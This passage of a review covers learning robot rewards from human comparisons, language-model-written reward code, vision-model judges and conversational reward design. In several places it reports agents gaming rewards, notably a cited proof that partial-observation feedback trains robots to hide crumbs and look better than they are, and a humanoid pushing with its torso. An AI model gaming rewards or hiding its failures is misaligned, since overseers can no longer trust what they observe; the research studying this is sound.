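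Scores may be no more stable than comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how often one person scored two similar items at least 15 points apart in two collections of human scores for chatbot conversations. The typical person did this on more than half of the similar pairs in one collection and about a third in the other. The items weren't identical, so some of these differences may have been deliberate.

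These figures concern text, and people may be more or less consistent about short clips of robots. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) is closer. It has people choose suitable actions for a robot, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios, and gives more weight to participants whose choices stay the same. This reduces the influence of careless answers, but it also gives more weight to people who consistently apply a mistaken rule. Someone who is still learning what they want from a robot might lose influence for changing their answers, even with good reason.

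Inconsistency also makes disagreement between people harder to interpret. In the racing game study by Ma and colleagues, people agreed with each other on 78.5% of pairs. By the formula above, two people with identical tastes would agree that often if each made a mistake about 12% of the time. The disagreement could therefore reflect different tastes, carelessness or both. Repeating some questions would help to separate these causes.

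Software can also avoid pairs that are too similar to judge, as it does when it chooses questions by information gain. In *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the software learns which clips people can tell apart and asks mostly about clearly different ones. In tests with simulated users who skipped many close pairs, this method beat five others on all nine robot tasks at one skipping rate and on eight of nine at a higher rate. But avoiding close pairs may leave the software with little information about fine distinctions that matter to the person.

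### What the video leaves out

Some mistakes come from what a clip doesn't show. Suppose a cleaning robot sweeps crumbs under a mat in five seconds in one clip and into a bin in ten seconds in the other. If the camera doesn't show the crumbs under the mat, people may pick the first clip because the floor looks just as clean and the robot finishes sooner. They would make the same choice if asked again, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal the mistake, and lowering β wouldn't correct it.

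*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem with a mathematical model that separates what happened from what a person who saw only part of it believes happened. The paper proves that learning from such judgements can produce agents that make their behaviour look better than it is. In the example, the robot would learn to hide crumbs because hiding them earns more approval than removing them. More answers of the same kind would only make the software more confident in the wrong reward.

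Missing information can affect how people judge an agent's decisions as well as its outcomes. If a robot takes a long way round a wet floor that is out of view, a person who judges by regret will think the detour is pointless. A wider camera angle or a note about the floor could correct this. Short clips also leave out what happens next, so people have to guess what the agent will do.

### When people prefer the clip with the lower return

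A person's answer can conflict with the ground-truth reward without being a mistake, although researchers usually count it as one. In the window-opening experiment in *Residual Reward Models*, volunteers could consult each clip's total reward when they found a pair hard to judge. The paper shows one example pair and reports that in comparisons of this kind, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total. Its explanation is that a clip can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. The paper doesn't report how often volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip across all comparisons.

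The ground-truth reward for this task measures only how close the window is to being open and how close the robot's hand is to the handle, so it leaves out smooth or direct movement. Volunteers who preferred the graceful clip may have made a mistake if they cared only about opening the window, but if they wanted the robot to move gracefully, their answer is correct and the reward is incomplete.

The conflict could also come from adding up the reward within each clip. Suppose one clip starts with the window half open and the robot's hand resting on the handle, and nothing moves for 50 steps. At 4 points per step, the clip earns 200. In the other clip, the hand crosses the table, grips the handle and starts to pull. Its reward rises steadily from 0 to 4, for a total of about 100. A person who judges the robot's decisions would prefer the second clip, and the ground-truth reward might support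 that choice if the comparison accounted for where each clip started and ended. The mistake in this case is comparing the clips by partial return, and not the person's judgment or the reward itself.

This affects any error rate based on total reward. In the first rewording experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 45% of the control group's answers would count as wrong by partial return but only 30% by regret, with the same people, clips and reward in both calculations.

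Displaying the total may also have influenced the volunteers. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed partial return without telling people to use it, the share of answers that matched it rose from 49% to 75%. The volunteers who chose the clip with the lower total did so despite seeing the total, which suggests they had a reason. Other answers may have reflected the total more than the volunteer's own judgement, particularly because the researchers had asked volunteers to avoid ties.

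Researchers can try to tell these cases apart by showing the person what the reward measures and how each clip continues, then asking again. If the person changes their answer, they had probably missed something. If they keep it, the researchers should check whether the reward leaves out something the person cares about, and whether partial return is the right way to compare the clips.

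## Picking a reward by watching the behaviour it produces

People can choose between finished agents instead of teaching a reward by comparing short clips. A language model writes several reward functions in code, software trains an agent on each one, and a person watches the agents and picks the best. In one set of trials, five volunteers who did this got better rewards than the language model produced without feedback, although the gain was only about 1% on two of the five tasks. The method also depends on people being able to see the problems that matter. One simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's arm but at one point pressed on it with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

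### How a round works

Most of these systems repeat the same steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and information about the simulator, often its source code, and writes several candidate rewards.
2. Software checks that each one runs, then trains a separate agent on it.
3. A person, a task metric or another AI model judges the agents.
4. The language model receives the winning code, with notes on how training went, and writes a new set.

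*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which introduces a benchmark called BIRD for comparing such systems, shows one round for a robot arm that has to press a button. All eight candidate rewards ran without errors, but the best one produced an agent that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never did. Practitioners often missed differences this large when they chose between rewards by reading them, but the differences are obvious in a video.

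The candidates are usually weighted sums, and later rounds mostly adjust the weights. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ICPL*, a paper on in-context preference learning, give an example in which a simulated humanoid has to run as fast as possible and a program does the choosing. The best reward in the first round was

R = 0.5 × speed + 0.25 × closeness to a target speed + 0.25 × gentleness of movement

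A person who picks the winners tunes the reward's weights without having to see them. Over the next three rounds, the weight on speed rose to 0.6, 0.7 and then 0.8. The fifth round lowered it to 0.7 and added a term for staying upright. By then the task metric had risen from 5.8 to 8.2.

### Human trials of ICPL

ICPL generates six candidates in each of five rounds. The person picks the best and worst videos, and the language model receives both rewards, with instructions to build on the good one. It also receives a record of how each term changed during training and a description of how the earlier winners differed. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, finding the worst of the rest takes four, and choosing among the five winners at the end takes another four. The total is

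5 × (5 + 4) + 4 = 49

With 49 simulated comparisons, ICPL beat PEBBLE and two other comparison-based methods that had 15,000 each, on all seven of the harder tasks. The comparison is uneven because PEBBLE starts with no information about the task, while ICPL's language model is given the task description and the simulator's code. A fairer baseline is the same language model writing 30 rewards with no feedback. On Ant, a four-legged robot, this baseline scored 9.35, compared with PEBBLE's 8.54. Much of ICPL's advantage over PEBBLE therefore comes from information the language model has before it receives any preferences.

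Yu and colleagues then recruited seven students aged 19 to 30 who had no experience with the tasks. Five of them each took one robot task and went through the whole process five times. The table shows each student's best result from the five runs. Higher scores are better for every task, and the quadcopter's score is the negative of its distance from the target.

| Task | 30 rewards, no feedback | Volunteer's picks | Simulated picks |
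|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter: hover at a point | −0.041 | −0.018 | −0.020 |
| Ant: run fast | 9.35 | 11.14 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid: run fast | 8.31 | 8.39 | 9.23 |
| Shadow hand: turn an object | 9.48 | 10.74 | 13.23 |
| Allegro hand: turn an object | 23.88 | 24.13 | 25.03 |

The comparison puts the volunteers at a disadvantage because they had only videos, while the baseline used the task metric to find the best of its 30 rewards. But the evidence is weak, with only one volunteer per task. For the Allegro hand, the gain of 0.26 is far smaller than the standard deviation of 7.9 between the baseline's runs. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, report the same figures as averages of the five runs, but this can't be right for the quadcopter. Its score never exceeds zero, and five such scores that average −0.018 could not have the reported standard deviation of 0.29.

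The researchers left out three tasks that the language model solved without help. They also left out a task in which a robot dog had to follow random commands, because people couldn't tell from the videos whether it was obeying. Each run took two to three days, with waits of several hours between rounds while the agents trained.

The other two volunteers worked on a goal with no task metric, making a humanoid "jump like a real human". The language model's rewards usually made the humanoid lift one leg and push off with the other. In the first round, one volunteer passed over a humanoid that left the ground this way and chose one that tried to jump with both legs but never took off. Selecting for height off the ground would have ruled out that attempt. By the fifth and sixth rounds, it had led to a humanoid that bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping.

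Twenty more people compared the resulting jump with one from the baseline without feedback, and 17 preferred the volunteer's. All 20 judged the same two videos, so the vote shows that this jump looked better, but not how often the method would win. The two papers also disagree about who chose the baseline's video. *ICPL* says a volunteer picked the best one, while *Extending Test-Time Scaling* says GPT-4o did. If GPT-4o, a language model, made the choice, it may have chosen badly.

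### Picking the wrong winner

Yu and colleagues describe one volunteer's choices for the running humanoid. In the first round, the six agents scored 0.6, 2.7, 4.5, 0.2, 2.5 and 5.9 on the task metric, which the volunteer couldn't see. The volunteer rejected the two robots that mostly spun around and correctly judged two others slow. The last two ran in slightly different directions, which made their speeds hard to compare, and the volunteer picked the one that scored 4.5 over the one that scored 5.9.

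The volunteer's picks still improved overall in later rounds, scoring 4.5, 6.1, 6.8, 6.4 and 7.0, even though the fourth was again the second best available. A second-best reward can contain the right terms with poor weights, and the language model can fix the weights in the next round. Nobody repeated the run with the best picks, so the effect of these mistakes on the scores is unknown.

The code behind these picks contains another mistake that no video would have revealed. It is meant to penalise forceful movement, extreme joint angles and large actions, but for each one it subtracts a number that shrinks towards zero as the problem gets worse. The robot therefore loses slightly less reward when it uses more force. The error is in the winning rewards from the first four rounds. It did little harm because each term could change the reward by at most 0.02 per step, but anyone who later increased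 the weights on these terms to make the robot gentler would have had the opposite effect.

How often the best candidate wins depends on how many comparisons it has to survive. Suppose eight candidates enter a knockout and the person chooses the better of any two with probability p. The best candidate has to win three times, so it survives with probability

P = p³

A person who compares eight candidates in a knockout has a 51% chance of picking the best one if they judge each pair correctly 80% of the time, and an 86% chance if they are right 95% of the time. If they instead watch the candidates one after another in random order and keep a running favourite, the chance at 80% accuracy falls to about 42%, because an early favourite has to win up to seven comparisons. Asking each knockout question three times and taking the majority answer raises the chance from 51% to 72%, but takes 21 comparisons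 instead of seven. With each question asked once, the chance of picking the best of eight in all five rounds of candidates is p¹⁵, where p is the person's accuracy. That is 4% at 80% accuracy and 46% at 95%.

These figures are based on the assumptions that every comparison is equally hard and that errors are independent. The first assumption makes mistakes look more harmful than they are, because people mostly confuse candidates that are close, and choosing the slightly worse one does little harm. The spinning robots, for example, were never close to winning. The second assumption can make the process look safer than it is, because something the video doesn't show can cause the same mistake in every comparison.

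### Keeping more than one candidate

A system can also limit the damage by not eliminating candidates after a single loss. In *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024), people watch pairs of videos, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and pick the better one or call a tie. They also tick boxes for what the agent did well and what needs work, and the language model receives this feedback when it revises the reward. *REvolve* is designed for tasks such as driving, where a measure of success may be as hard to write as the reward itself.

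REvolve turns the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If two agents have ratings A and B, the expected result for the first is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Elo ratings use the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. After each comparison, the first agent's rating changes by K × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, E is the expected result, and K sets the size of the change. If K is 32 and an agent rated 1600 wrongly loses to one rated 1500, its rating falls to about 1580 and its rival's rises to about 1520. The better agent is still ahead, whereas a knockout would have eliminated it.

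The system also keeps several groups of rewards, and a new reward joins a group if its rating is at least the group's average. The language model creates new rewards by changing one term of an existing reward or by combining terms from two. Hazra and colleagues report that their agents outperformed those from earlier systems at driving, running and opening a door with a robot hand. The earlier systems included Eureka, a 2023 system that keeps only the best reward each round.

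*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* is a more controlled test of the search itself. It compared six methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks in four groups, with the same language model writing every reward. Five of the methods trained 40 agents per search, and the sixth trained four. REvolve did best in three of the groups and came behind a method called RDA in the fourth. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest. No people took part in the searches, and in these runs REvolve ranked its candidates by the benchmark's own reward or success measure. The result therefore supports keeping several candidates but is not evidence about human ratings.

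Extra rounds of revision seem to help mainly when the first attempts fail. With a budget of 16 candidate rewards, Eureka did about equally well on seven of ten tasks whether it generated them in one round or many. On the other three, a single round did worst.

The benchmark also used EPIC to measure how far the winning rewards were from the benchmark's own. Across 40 cases (four methods on ten tasks), the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten from the first round to the last, even though the agents improved. Selecting rewards by their results can therefore find a reward that trains well in one simulator without recovering the reward used for scoring. Such a reward could be overfit in the way Booth and colleagues describe, and watching the agent in the same simulator wouldn't reveal the overfitting.

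### Letting a vision model watch first

Comparing every pair of five agents takes ten comparisons a round. In the Gran Turismo system, Ma and colleagues used a vision model, GPT-4.1, for these comparisons. A person watched only the winner of each round and wrote comments for the language model. The goal was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

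The researchers ran the system ten times and compared it with two variants. In one, the language model wrote only one reward per round, so there was nothing to choose between. In the other, a language model wrote the comments. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time off the track or touching other cars than the worst of five agents trained on an expert-designed reward. GT Sophy, the expert-designed agent, can beat top human players.

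| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid agents | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Better average finish than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Only the gap between ten valid agents and three is too large to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.003, Fisher's exact test). Human comments on the winner therefore clearly helped, but it is uncertain whether choosing among several rewards did. One of the researchers wrote all the comments, so a non-expert might not do as well.

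GPT-4.1 agreed with people's choices 74% of the time, close to the 79% rate at which people agreed with each other. Most of that agreement was possible without the video. GPT-4.1 agreed with people 71% of the time when given only the recorded positions, speeds and other data, and 63% of the time when given only the video. The agents it judged had trained for a fifth as long as the final ones, so it could reject a reward that produces good behaviour only after longer training.

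A newer model, Claude Opus 5, has a different weakness, which is that it misjudges strong agents. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, it rated weak agents about as accurately as people did. For agents with high benchmark scores, its ratings were off by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. It was therefore least reliable late in a search, when most candidates are good.

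Even so, a visual check can catch problems that don't show up in a success rate. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced RDA, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid the task of pushing a package with both hands. After two rounds it delivered the package every time, but by leaning its torso against it. A vision model detected this, and the system rewrote the reward so that pushing counted only when both hands touched the package. The score for following instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.68, but those scores came from GPT-4.1, another vision model, and people might not have agreed with them.

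### What people can see in a video

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested how well people judge finished agents. Two of its authors rated 257 clips without knowing which method had produced them. They rated every clip for completion (whether the agent achieved the task) and most clips for naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected). The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

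| Group of tasks | Rank correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: a robot arm handles objects | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo: simple simulated robots | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax: a robot helps with personal care | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench: a humanoid walks or crawls | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two low correlations have opposite causes. In Assistax, the raters were too generous. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place, and force is even harder to see. The robot that pressed with over 3 kilonewtons was in this group, and it earned at least 75% of the available benchmark reward.

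A low correlation with the benchmark does not always mean that people judged poorly. In HumanoidBench, the raters were probably right and the benchmark wrong. Nine of the 67 agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two controllers by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned similar rewards. A person watching them would have rejected both, but a system that selected by score could have kept them.

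The two raters agreed more about completion (a rank correlation of 0.83) than about naturalness (0.54). When a rater unknowingly rated the same clip twice, the correlations were 0.91 for completion and 0.71 for naturalness. Some of the disagreement about naturalness therefore comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves, and the rest may reflect different expectations. These figures are rough because each is based on at most 24 clips and both raters knew the tasks well.

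Asking people how sure they are wouldn't reliably flag the bad ratings. High-confidence ratings were the closest to the benchmark, but low-confidence ratings were slightly closer than medium-confidence ones. A better remedy would be to show people the missing information, such as the peak force, beside the video. The researchers recommend giving vision models this kind of data, and people probably need it just as much.

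### Choosing clips that show the difference

Better clips could also help. A random recording may show two agents doing the same thing for most of its length. HIGHLIGHTS, a method from 2018, picks out the moments when an agent's choice matters most. One version measures importance as

importance = Q(s, best action) − Q(s, second-best action)

Q is the return the agent expects after taking an action in state s. The moment when a car reaches its motorway exit scores highly, because missing the exit means a long detour. But if two good agents both take the exit, their highlights look alike even if they drive differently elsewhere.

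Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, look for moments when the agents disagree. Their software follows one agent and asks at each step what the other would do. When the answers differ, it lets both continue from the same point for a few steps. It then adds up both agents' valuations of each end state, after putting them on a common scale from 0 to 1, and calculates

importance = |V(end state of agent 1) − V(end state of agent 2)|

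If the two agents value one end state at 0.9 and 0.8 and the other at 0.3 and 0.2, the importance of their disagreement is 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. If they overtake a lorry on different sides and end up in the same place, the importance is zero. The software then swaps the agents' roles and repeats the process. People see the five most important disagreements, with both agents on screen together.

Amitai and Amir tested these clips in two user studies, using the game Frogger and a simulated motorway. People were significantly better at identifying the superior agent with disagreement clips than with HIGHLIGHTS, and at least as good at recognising how the agents' behaviour differed. ICPL and REvolve show people ordinary recordings. Disagreement clips might have helped the ICPL volunteer, who had to compare robots running in different directions.

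The method can miss important differences between agents that come from different candidate rewards, because the software measures importance by the agents' own valuations. If neither reward counts the force on a patient's arm, the agents may value pressing gently and pressing hard equally, and the software would then leave the difference out. Always including the moments of greatest force or speed would reduce this risk, but someone has to know which quantities to watch.

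Other studies of such summaries use easier or different tasks. *From Actions to Words* (2025) compares written summaries with highlight videos by having people recognise three agents, one that pursues the goal, one that is short-sighted and one that acts at random. These are much easier to tell apart than candidates in a late round of reward design. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines highlights with graphs of what each part of the reward contributes, and asks people what the agent prioritises. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) is closer to picking a reward, because people choose the better of two robots and then rank several robots from pairwise summaries.

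## Describing the reward in conversation

People can also describe what they want in ordinary language. A language model then either writes reward code from their description, or reads a record of the agent's behaviour and judges whether it fits the description. In two studies with 30 people in total, a model that prompted people to reflect predicted their later judgements better than one that didn't, by 9 and 12 percentage points. But people gave those judgements only after the conversation, so the model's suggestions may have influenced them.

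### Turning words into code

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a short instruction, such as "push the chair to the marked position", and a Python description of the simulated world. GPT-4 wrote a reward function, and software ran it to catch errors before an agent was trained on it. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, the agents learned about as well as, or better than, agents trained on expert-tuned rewards.

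A person could then watch a video of the agent and comment, and GPT-4 would revise the code. When the instruction was to make a four-legged robot lie down, the robot ended up the wrong way round, and a comment about its torso fixed this. On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to about 100% in one case where GPT-4 also had an expert's reward for a similar task to work from. Comments helped less without such an example. Xie and colleagues say people can use the method without expertise in programming or reinforcement learning, but they wrote all the comments themselves. They looked only at the videos and learning curves, as an ordinary user would, but they knew what kind of comment helps a model write a reward.

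A survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), notes that a person's words have to become code that compiles, runs and reflects what the person meant. Software can check the first two, but these systems often fail at the third, even when the description is good.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how well Gemini 3 could write rewards from descriptions of a goal, using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare its rewards with a ground-truth reward. They gave the model either no description, a description like one a careful stakeholder might write, or a very detailed one written by another model that had read the ground-truth code. For an insulin reward that prioritised health risks, the average coefficient was 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the stakeholder-style description and 0.21 with the detailed one, so the descriptions barely helped. In a traffic task, the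 detailed description led to a perfect score when the goal was to maximise average speed, but only 0.17 when the goal was to balance speed against safe distances. A non-expert may therefore describe a goal well and still get a bad reward from such a system.

The same model did much better on insulin when it used the description to choose between pairs of imagined outcomes and software inferred the weights from its choices. The coefficient rose to about 0.85. This method didn't solve the traffic trade-off, where the score was at most 0.20. Each figure is an average of three runs, and no people took part.

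Some instructions also need a reward that depends on what the agent did earlier. To follow "Deliver all the supplies of one type before switching to another," the agent must be scored on what it delivered last, but ordinary reward code takes only the current state and action as input, and these may not include that information. When writing such rewards, GPT-4o often used variables that didn't exist. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* splits the reward into one part that scores the agent's choice of the next subtask, given the previous one, and another that scores how the agent carries out that subtask.

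Thirty non-experts on Prolific watched videos of the resulting agents and rated how well the agents followed written instructions, on a scale of 1 to 5. For the instruction about supplies, agents trained on the two-part rewards averaged 4.76, compared with 2.42 for those trained on ordinary rewards. For an instruction about the order in which to chop vegetables, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. The study shows that non-experts could see the difference, but because the researchers supplied the instructions, it doesn't show that non-experts could have written instructions that worked as well.

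Results also vary greatly between attempts. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that the average machine-written reward fails, and that finding a good one takes several runs. This is one reason to train agents on several candidate rewards and let a person choose among the agents by watching videos of them.

### Using the model itself as the reward

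In a survey of the field, Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish models that write reward code from models that act as the reward. An early example of the second kind is by Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*. After each training episode, their software sends GPT-3 a text with four parts:

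- a description of the task
- the user's description of the goal, or a few examples with explanations
- what the agent did
- a question asking whether this fits the user's goal.

If GPT-3 answers yes, the agent gets a reward of 1, and otherwise 0. The user writes their part once, before training starts.

In a game about splitting money, GPT-3 needed just one example with a short explanation to learn which offers a simulated user would reject. Without the explanation, its accuracy fell by 32% on average. In a longer negotiation over books, hats and balls, Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3 three examples of a style such as "stubborn", each with an explanation. The resulting agents negotiated in the right style 80% of the time, compared with 33% when the reward came from a conventional model trained on the same examples and 84% with the true reward.

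Ten people then chose a negotiating style of their own, such as polite, ambitious or considerate. Each picked three sample negotiations, said whether each one showed the style, and explained why. They later rated an agent trained on their answers at 3.72 out of 5 for how well it matched the style. An agent trained on the same examples with the yes and no labels swapped got 1.56.

In this pilot, unlike in the trials of Text2Reward and the two-part rewards, people described a goal of their own and then judged an agent trained on it. But the comparison was an easy one. An agent trained to be rude should lose to almost any other agent when the user wants politeness, and the pilot didn't include a negotiator with no particular style.

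A model that acts as the reward can handle words like "considerate" that would be hard to turn into a formula, and it can evaluate a whole sequence of events. But someone has to pay for the model to judge every episode of training, and nobody can read the reward in advance to see what it will approve. Its yes-or-no answers also give an agent no credit for getting closer to the goal.

### A conversation that prompts reflection

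Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, added a dialogue to this approach. Their system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), starts from the idea that people often haven't worked out what they want in an unfamiliar situation. It works as follows:

1. The user names a value, such as respect.
2. Software sorts recorded trajectories into clusters of similar behaviour and shows the user the most typical one from each. The user says whether the agent acts respectfully and explains why in one to three sentences.
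3. A language model reads the answers, guesses which features of the behaviour the user is relying on, and suggests others to consider. The user responds to the guess and the suggestions.
4. If this has changed the user's mind, they can go back and explain the first clips again.
5. The model judges a separate pool of trajectories, and the user explains the one it is least sure about.
6. The whole conversation becomes part of the model's instructions, and the model then serves as the reward.

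In step 5, the software measures uncertainty from the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible labels:

uncertainty = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the uncertainty is 0.9, and if they are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.02. Measuring uncertainty helps choose informative questions, as in learning from pairwise comparisons. In the finished reward, a trajectory earns 1 if "respectful" is the more probable label and 0 otherwise.

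*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives a simplified example of step 3. An agent picks apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each with a different owner. The model guesses that the user cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It then suggests considering whether the agent helps pick up garbage and whether it "steals apples from other agents".

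### What the two studies found

In the first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo taught IRDA what respectful behaviour meant to them in the apple orchards. In the second, nine people taught it how a self-driving car should choose between two harmful outcomes, such as hitting a pedestrian and sacrificing a passenger. The first group was mostly unfamiliar with reinforcement learning, while the second was more familiar, averaging 3.55 on a scale from 1 to 5.

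After the conversation, everyone in a given study labelled the same 50 scenarios. The researchers used 20 of these to test how well each reward predicted the person's labels. They used the other 30 to train small neural networks for comparison, some on one person's labels and some on the whole group's. The main baseline was a language model that saw people's explanations of the clips but not the reflective part of the dialogue. The table gives accuracy on the test scenarios, where guessing would score about 50%.

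| | Apple orchards | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on the person's own 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |
| Average length of the conversation | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |

IRDA's advantage over the model without reflection was clear in the first study (p = 0.002) but borderline in the second (p = 0.05). IRDA needed only four explained examples per person in the orchards and six for the car.

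Using fewer examples doesn't necessarily mean less work for the user. In the car study, labelling 30 scenarios would have taken about seven minutes at the speed people worked. A network trained on those labels was right 79% of the time, whereas IRDA was right 65% of the time after an 18-minute conversation. The network had an advantage because the researchers gave it each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers. A network that had to learn from images was right 67% of the time. In the orchards, where nobody had picked out the relevant features in advance, the conversation took about twice as long as labelling 30 clips would have, but it produced a better reward.

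People had very different ideas of respect. Blair and colleagues found 12 features in participants' explanations, including whether the agent blocked others, whether it collected garbage before apples, and whether it entered an orchard only after that orchard's owner had entered its own. One person used a single feature and three people used seven. Only two people used the same set. Some features depend on the order of events, so they would be hard to express in ordinary reward code for the same reason as the instruction about supplies.

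A network trained on 630 labels from the whole group did no better than guessing, but networks trained on one person's 30 labels did. This suggests that people were applying different standards, though some of the disagreement could be carelessness. For the car, people agreed more and used more of the same features, mainly the number of casualties and whether pedestrians were obeying traffic rules, and pooling everyone's labels worked well.

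Blair and colleagues didn't train any agents, but they argue in the earlier version of their paper that an agent's accuracy tends to follow the accuracy of its reward, as Kwon and colleagues had found. That is less reassuring when the reward is wrong about a third of the time, because an agent that trains for long enough may find behaviour that is wrongly rewarded. The measured accuracy of the reward is probably out of date, since the language models named in the two versions are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, and current models are far more capable.

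### From objectives to features to weights

IRDA's reward is computed by a language model. Shi and Knox propose a three-stage process that also begins with questions but produces a weighted sum that anyone can read.

The first is the series of "why" questions, which turns wishes such as "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" into a basic objective (less time) and then into a measurable quantity (trip duration in seconds). Some measurable stand-ins for an objective are riskier. For avoiding collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), but an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian scores badly on both, while hitting the pedestrian at low speed may hardly affect either measure. They recommend using several stand-ins when an agent might exploit one.

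The second stage uses the diagram of causes and effects to drop any quantity whose direct causes the reward already covers. Each quantity has a score, which is higher if, for instance, the quantity is harder to measure. If tolls score 1, fuel scores 3 and total trip cost scores 5, the reward should include tolls and fuel, for a combined score of 4, and leave out total trip cost. If total trip cost scored only 2, it would replace both. In larger diagrams, standard algorithms for finding bottlenecks in networks can find exactly which set of quantities has the lowest combined score while blocking every path from the root causes to the outcomes the person cares about.

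This stage can lose information. Fuel use is distance multiplied by fuel per kilometre, so under this rule those two quantities together cover it. But a weighted sum of the two can't reproduce their product, so the reward may rank some trips wrongly even with the best possible weights.

The third stage sets the weights by asking about made-up outcomes. Suppose only time and money matter, and the person values a minute at somewhere between $0 and $1.20. The software offers a 30-minute trip for $10 or a 20-minute trip for $16. Anyone who picks the faster trip values a minute at 60 cents or more, so the software discards the lower half of the range. Five such questions narrow the range to less than 4 cents. With n features, each answer cuts away part of an n-dimensional region, and the number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to

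n × log(nR/ε)

where R is the size of the starting region and ε is the precision required.

The software never asks about anything that earlier answers have settled, so the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox consider this an advantage, but it also means the software can't detect a mistake. If someone who values a minute at 50 cents picks the faster trip by accident, every later question concerns values above 60 cents. Honest answers to those questions then lead the software to a figure just over 60 cents. The repeated comparisons of chatbot answers showed that people do make such mistakes.

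Nobody has tested the process with people, and Shi and Knox report no experiments with simulated users either. It is unclear whether people can judge invented outcomes sensibly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues raise this question about their own method, in which the imagined outcomes may be physically impossible. Shi and Knox suggest rounding the numbers and keeping the outcomes realistic.

### Forming preferences while answering

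Most methods for learning rewards treat a preference as something a person already has and only needs to communicate. Blair and colleagues draw on psychological research which holds that, in new situations, people often construct their preferences as they are asked about them. If so, the questions help determine the reward as well as reveal it.

Their interviews support this. Many participants began with a simple idea of respect, such as staying in one's own orchard, and refined it when they saw clips that didn't fit or read the model's suggestions. Seven of the 21 went back to explain the first clips again. In the car study, only one of nine did, and another participant said their rules had stayed the same. People seem to form new preferences more readily about unfamiliar matters than about ones they already have firm views on.

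There is a good case that describing the reward in conversation leads to better rewards. A person who asks a robot to open a cabinet may not have thought about whether it should pull the handle or the edge of the door, and a question can bring this up before the robot does any damage. In the largest of these studies, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 predicted 388 people's decisions about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal bread, and which email addresses are valid. Some participants answered GPT-4's questions for five minutes, while others wrote a description of their preferences or labelled examples. The questions often led to better predictions than the other methods. People also reported that answering them took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't anticipated. The study didn't train an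 agent, but specifying a reward also requires people to put vague preferences into words.

A suggestion can also give users a preference they didn't have. In the orchard example, the word "steals" implies that taking the apples is wrong, and a user who had thought of the orchards as shared might go along with it. Wording can change answers even when the goal is fixed, as it did when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reworded the question about driving clips. They chose the wordings by ranking candidates on how likely each was to steer people towards a particular account of preference.

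A model's output can also reflect assumptions that the user never stated. When Gemini 3 had no description of the traffic goal, it still wrote a reward with a coefficient of 0.67 for maximising speed, evidently on the assumption that faster traffic was better. A user who wanted something else would have had to notice and object. Kwon and colleagues found a subtler case when they asked GPT-3 to pick out fair or efficient outcomes in well-known games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its accuracy fell for most goals when they shuffled the payoffs, and they suspect that it had relied partly on memorised standard versions of the games.

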